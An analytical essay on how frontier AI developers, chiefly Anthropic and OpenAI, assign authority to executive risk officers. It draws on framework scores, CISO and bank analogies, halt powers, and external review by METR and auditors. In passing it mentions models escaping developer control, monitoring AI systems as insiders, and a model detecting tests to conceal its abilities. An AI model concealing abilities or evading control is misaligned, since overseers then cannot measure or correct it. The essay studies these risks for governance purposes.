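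## Risk officers at the companies that build frontier AI

Some harms from AI can be corrected later, as when an insurer pays claims that its AI wrongly rejected. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also have to prevent irreversible harms, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Judging by what they publish, very few of these companies have an executive whose job is to check these risks.

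### What twelve developers have put in writing

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that did so against 65 criteria. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A score of 25% means partial coverage with few details, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

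Anthropic scored 75% on whether it has an executive risk officer, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the other eight companies scored 0%. Cohere got some credit because its CEO delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, and G42 because several of its roles resemble a risk officer's. The average score is 12.5%. The median is 0%, and would be even if the top four companies had all scored 100%.

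These scores are based on documents, so they can miss a strong officer the company has never written about, and they don't show whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had led people to expect. They took their criteria from an earlier paper by their own organisation, SaferAI, which also helped G42 write its framework. A high score therefore shows that a framework matches SaferAI's idea of good risk management, which borrows from banking, aviation and nuclear power.

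Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall scores, 34% and 33%, but they organise oversight in nearly opposite ways.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
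| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |

Anthropic's document relies on one officer and an outside trust, while OpenAI's relies on an advisory group and a board committee. Neither company scored well on internal audit, which checks the other two lines in the three lines model. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 policy that the company has since rewritten.

### The officers and their powers

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its safety policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. A senior technical job gives the officer an excellent view of what the company is building, but an officer who helps to lead the research may have to judge their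 own results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose current version took effect in July 2026, sets out the officer's duties. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The CEO and the officer jointly approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on any plans that depend on it.

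This is more authority than most CISOs have, but how much more depends on what happens when the officer and the CEO disagree. Neither the approval procedure nor the list of duties covers that case. The officer has a veto if both have to agree, but is only an adviser if the CEO can go ahead alone. The policy's governance section also does not specify who the officer reports to, who sets the officer's pay, or who can dismiss them. Being a co-founder probably protects an officer from dismissal better than many formal rules would, but a successor hired from outside would not have that protection.

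The CEO and the officer normally approve a risk report first, then share it and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members are independent of the company and do not profit from its success, and directors they appointed now make up most of the board, according to Anthropic. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

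The policy lets staff bypass the officer by reporting violations to at least one executive who does not work under the officer or, if the complaint is about the officer, to a director. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. However, the policy does not explicitly give the officer the right to meet the board without the CEO, a right the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's CRO.

OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company 0% because they found no executive risk officer in its framework. Other people hold the powers they describe for that role. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can request information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. On paper, then,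 only the directors can stop a release against the leadership's wishes. The Head of Preparedness may have a great deal of influence in practice, but the framework doesn't guarantee a successor the same influence.

Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the role's responsibilities. It does better at naming risk owners, scoring 75% for delegating authority over risk to particular senior executives. Its 50% for internal audit was the highest score of the twelve. These arrangements are close to the usual corporate division between people who own risks and people who check them. However, the framework does not specify whether the Chief Responsible AI Officer can take a disagreement with a risk owner to the board, or delay a release in the meantime.

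### A chief risk officer who does not own the risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the grading criteria, proposes that each developer have a chief risk officer (CRO) who is accountable for how the company manages risk but does not make the decisions that create it. Senior managers own the risks, while the CRO and a central risk team track them, advise the managers and challenge them. A board committee oversees the managers, and internal auditors report to the board's audit committee. Campos and colleagues argue that without a separate adviser, managers are likely to give in to deadline pressure.

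Anthropic's officer does not fit this proposal well, because someone who approves a model's release shares ownership of the risk. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether the officer belongs to the first line, which decides, or the second, which advises and challenges. They still gave Anthropic 75%. The score is probably fair as a measure of how fully Anthropic describes the post, but it does not show that anyone at the company does what Campos and colleagues want a CRO to do.

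The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, divides responsibility in much the same way. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the most serious risks. The executives who run activities such as research and product development are responsible for managing those risks. At least one other executive, such as a CRO, supports and monitors this work and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangement works.

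Under this rule, a chief science officer who runs research could not be the executive who monitors the risks. Anthropic could still give its own post to such an officer without breaking the code, since it could assign the monitoring role to somebody else. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves legal duties that go beyond the policy to separate documents.

The code's rule is narrower than South Korea's ban on CISOs holding other posts, because it bars the officer only from the jobs that conflict most with the role. Neither rule specifies whom the officer reports to, so a developer could follow the code's rule and still have its CRO report to a CEO who wants the next model released quickly.

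### When the danger is the company's own product

A CISO mainly protects a company from outsiders breaking in, but at a frontier developer the main danger may be the model the company is trying to sell. When a CISO asks for a patch, the business loses a night's work, whereas a risk officer who thinks a new model is too dangerous is objecting to the company's main product. In this respect a bank's CRO is a better comparison, because a bank's losses also come largely from risks it chose to take.

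The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and preventing theft is ordinary work for a CISO. CISOs at software companies also have to worry about harm from their own products, such as the SolarWinds software that hackers used to reach the company's customers. Some security methods also apply to a model that misbehaves. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic planned to log all critical development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Security teams monitor employees who might be stealing data in much the same way.

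Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, the experience of CISOs seems most useful for preventing theft of models, less useful for preventing misuse, and least useful for controlling a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The best framework scored 74% on measures against theft and other unauthorised access, but the best score on safeguards against misuse was 40%, and the median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%. The researchers suggest that developers could borrow established methods for preventing unauthorised access, while suitable methods for the other two risks may not exist yet. Without a reliable way to test for loss of control, a risk officer would have little to report about it, even to the right superior.

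### When the conflict is in the CEO's strategy

Supporters of moving the CISO out of IT assume that the CEO can settle a conflict between security and delivery fairly. Doing so is harder at a company whose strategy depends on staying near the front of a race. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he wants Anthropic to set an example on safety that other companies feel pressure to follow. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

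An officer who thought that Anthropic should fall behind for the sake of safety would be disagreeing with the CEO, not with a head of research whom the CEO could overrule. A higher place in the hierarchy would therefore not help much. Banks whose CROs reported to the CEO did worse in the financial crisis than those whose CROs reported to the board, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

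The officer also has to work with the company's assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether or not that criticism is fair, an officer might find it hard to question such a view in a meeting if their boss had published it.

Competition can also change the rules that the officer enforces. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. An officer might reasonably agree, but one who could once point to a rule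 now has to persuade the CEO that stopping is worth it. Some firm commitments remain, such as delaying a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe.

A CEO who cares about safety can slow a company down faster than any committee. Boards are not always more cautious than CEOs, since banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the financial crisis. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint directors, which is meant to make the company's board different, but those directors can only act on what they learn.

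The remedy for this conflict is therefore to give the officer a direct line to the board and let the board, rather than the CEO, decide on the officer's pay and dismissal. This would also help the officer enforce the internal controls that Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says these controls should be strong enough to stop staff from misusing the models, "up to and including the company's CEO", which would be hard for an officer whom the CEO can fire to enforce.

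### When the worst harms are too rare to count

Most companies that hackers attack survive, and they and others can learn from what went wrong. Security staff also see failed attacks every day. Developers may get little practice with the catastrophes they fear most, and a long record without one reveals little. Suppose that one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another, with worse oversight, has a 2% chance. (The numbers are invented.) Their chances of getting through ten years without one are

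careful developer: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

careless developer: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The second developer is twice as dangerous, but both would most likely have a clean record after ten years. An executive at either company who wanted to cut the risk team's budget could point to that record. CIOs have a similar problem, because they get more credit for a launch than for preventing a breach, but it is worse for AI risk officers because they get so little feedback.

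Campos and colleagues reply that a developer can set a limit on the risk it will accept, then choose warning signs it can measure more often. In their made-up example, once a model solves 60% of the tasks in a test of hacking skills, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The officer can then check a test score and a security audit without waiting for a disaster. Aviation regulators also set limits on very rare events, allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

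The comparison with aviation slightly overstates how well AI models can be tested. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times without the testing changing how it behaves, but a model may detect a test and conceal some of its abilities. Campos and colleagues also admit that linking a test score to a probability of harm is still difficult. Developers have made little progress on this. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on numerical warning thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse.

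Until the measurements improve, an officer will often have to argue from judgment against people with a launch date and a revenue forecast. Independence therefore matters more for this officer than for a CISO, who can at least show the board a list of unpatched servers. Poor measurements are also a reason not to base the officer's pay on an absence of incidents, which may be luck.

### The power to halt training or release

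In the retailer's case, the CISO explained the flaw in the shopping app and left the launch decision to the manager who owned the risk. If the manager chose badly, the company could still switch the app off. A frontier developer may not have that option. It cannot recall a model's weights once someone has copied them, and Campos and colleagues point out that a loss of control could happen during training, before release. An officer who can only object and write to the board might be too slow to prevent the harm.

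The objection is that the power to halt makes the officer a risk owner, so managers could push for an early release and blame the officer for whatever followed. Managers may also take more risks because they expect the officer to catch any mistake, as may have happened at banks that appointed CROs. Campos and colleagues avoid this by leaving the decision with senior management. They still want development to stop when safeguards fall short of a level set in advance, so their scheme relies on a rule for much of what a powerful officer would otherwise do.

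A compromise would be to let the officer stop a training run or a release for a few days, and to let only the board restart it if the officer still objects. The officer would never have to approve a model, much like a bank's chief risk officer who has only a veto on loans. If the nearest competitor is 90 days behind, a three-day stop uses up only about 3% of the lead, compared with nearly half for a six-week delay. The officer could misuse even short stops, for example by calling one before every launch, but the board would notice this quickly.

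A right to halt a risky training run is of little use to an officer who doesn't know the run has started, and an officer outside the research department may not know. CISOs have the same problem when they move out of the IT department and notice fewer flaws. Anthropic addresses this by tending to choose senior technical people for its post, but that makes the officer less independent. A developer that chooses an outsider would need to notify that person automatically of large training runs and give them access to test results as they arrive.

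### Who decided on Anthropic's delay

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

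The announcement does not make clear who made the decision. The passage from Amodei's essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided" and names no officer, committee or director. Under the company's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide on development plans together, so the officer may have agreed to the delay or even proposed it. The board may also have been involved.

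The policy did not obviously require the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In April 2026, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The delay is therefore good evidence that a frontier developer can slow down voluntarily, but weak evidence about how much power its risk officer has. Testing that power would require a case in which the officer wanted to stop and the CEO did not.

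An earlier case has the same limitation. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. If the CEO is the person who holds models back, a new CEO with the same policy and the same officer might choose differently, and outsiders would not find out from the policy.

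The end of the delay may be a better test of the officer's standing than its start. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Someone has to judge whether that progress is good enough while competitors, who are rarely more than a few months behind, keep working. If Anthropic published who made that judgment, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed, readers would learn more about the officer's standing than they can from the job description.

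Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news could have caused the rise. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford to wait six weeks. A developer that was short of money and behind its competitors would find waiting harder, and its risk officer would need more protection.

### Outside reviewers and auditors

A developer can also have outsiders check its risks. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.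 METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A risk officer would probably not publish that about their own employer. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access matters as well as independence, because a reviewer with only the published report would have been as independent as METR but would have reached a more favourable conclusion.

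But METR has no authority to stop anything, and reviews like its can come late. Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the officer approve a risk report before sending it to the board. An external reviewer receives it within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, so the public may read the criticism more than a month after the company has made its decision. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board's. For now, it promises a full external review only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

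Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve them. The policy also rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. These rules reduce the risk of collusion that Kofman and Lawarree analysed. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may still soften some criticism, although METR does not seem to have done so.

Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have, and he writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Unlike an outside reviewer of finished reports, these evaluators could see a problem while the company can still change its plans. They would be much like risk officers, but they would work for a different employer and have no formal role in approving a model unless the company or the law gave them one.

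A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits are required every year, a developer cannot skip one when the results would be embarrassing. The requirement also covers companies that would never invite METR in.

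But a year between audits is a long time in this industry. Anthropic alone would publish two to four risk reports in that time, and METR estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year before. An auditor may find in March that a model released the previous June should have waited. That finding could improve the next decision, as an internal audit does at a bank, but it would not replace somebody who can object when the decision is made.

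The scope of the audits will matter as much as their frequency. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the procedures in its own policy, but not of whether the results were safe. A developer that had promised very little would pass such an audit most easily. California's law has a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. The company pays that fine, which at least spares an officer with little authority from having to answer personally for the company's broken promises.

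Outside checks and a risk officer can make each other more useful. An officer who knows that METR will read the full report has a better argument for delaying a release until the evidence is stronger, and can make it before the decision. The reviewer needs someone inside the company who knows which test results to ask for. If a developer could have only one, the choice would depend on what it lacked, because outsiders are better at telling the public what the CEO would prefer to leave out, while an officer with a right to halt is better at preventing a mistake that the company could not reverse.
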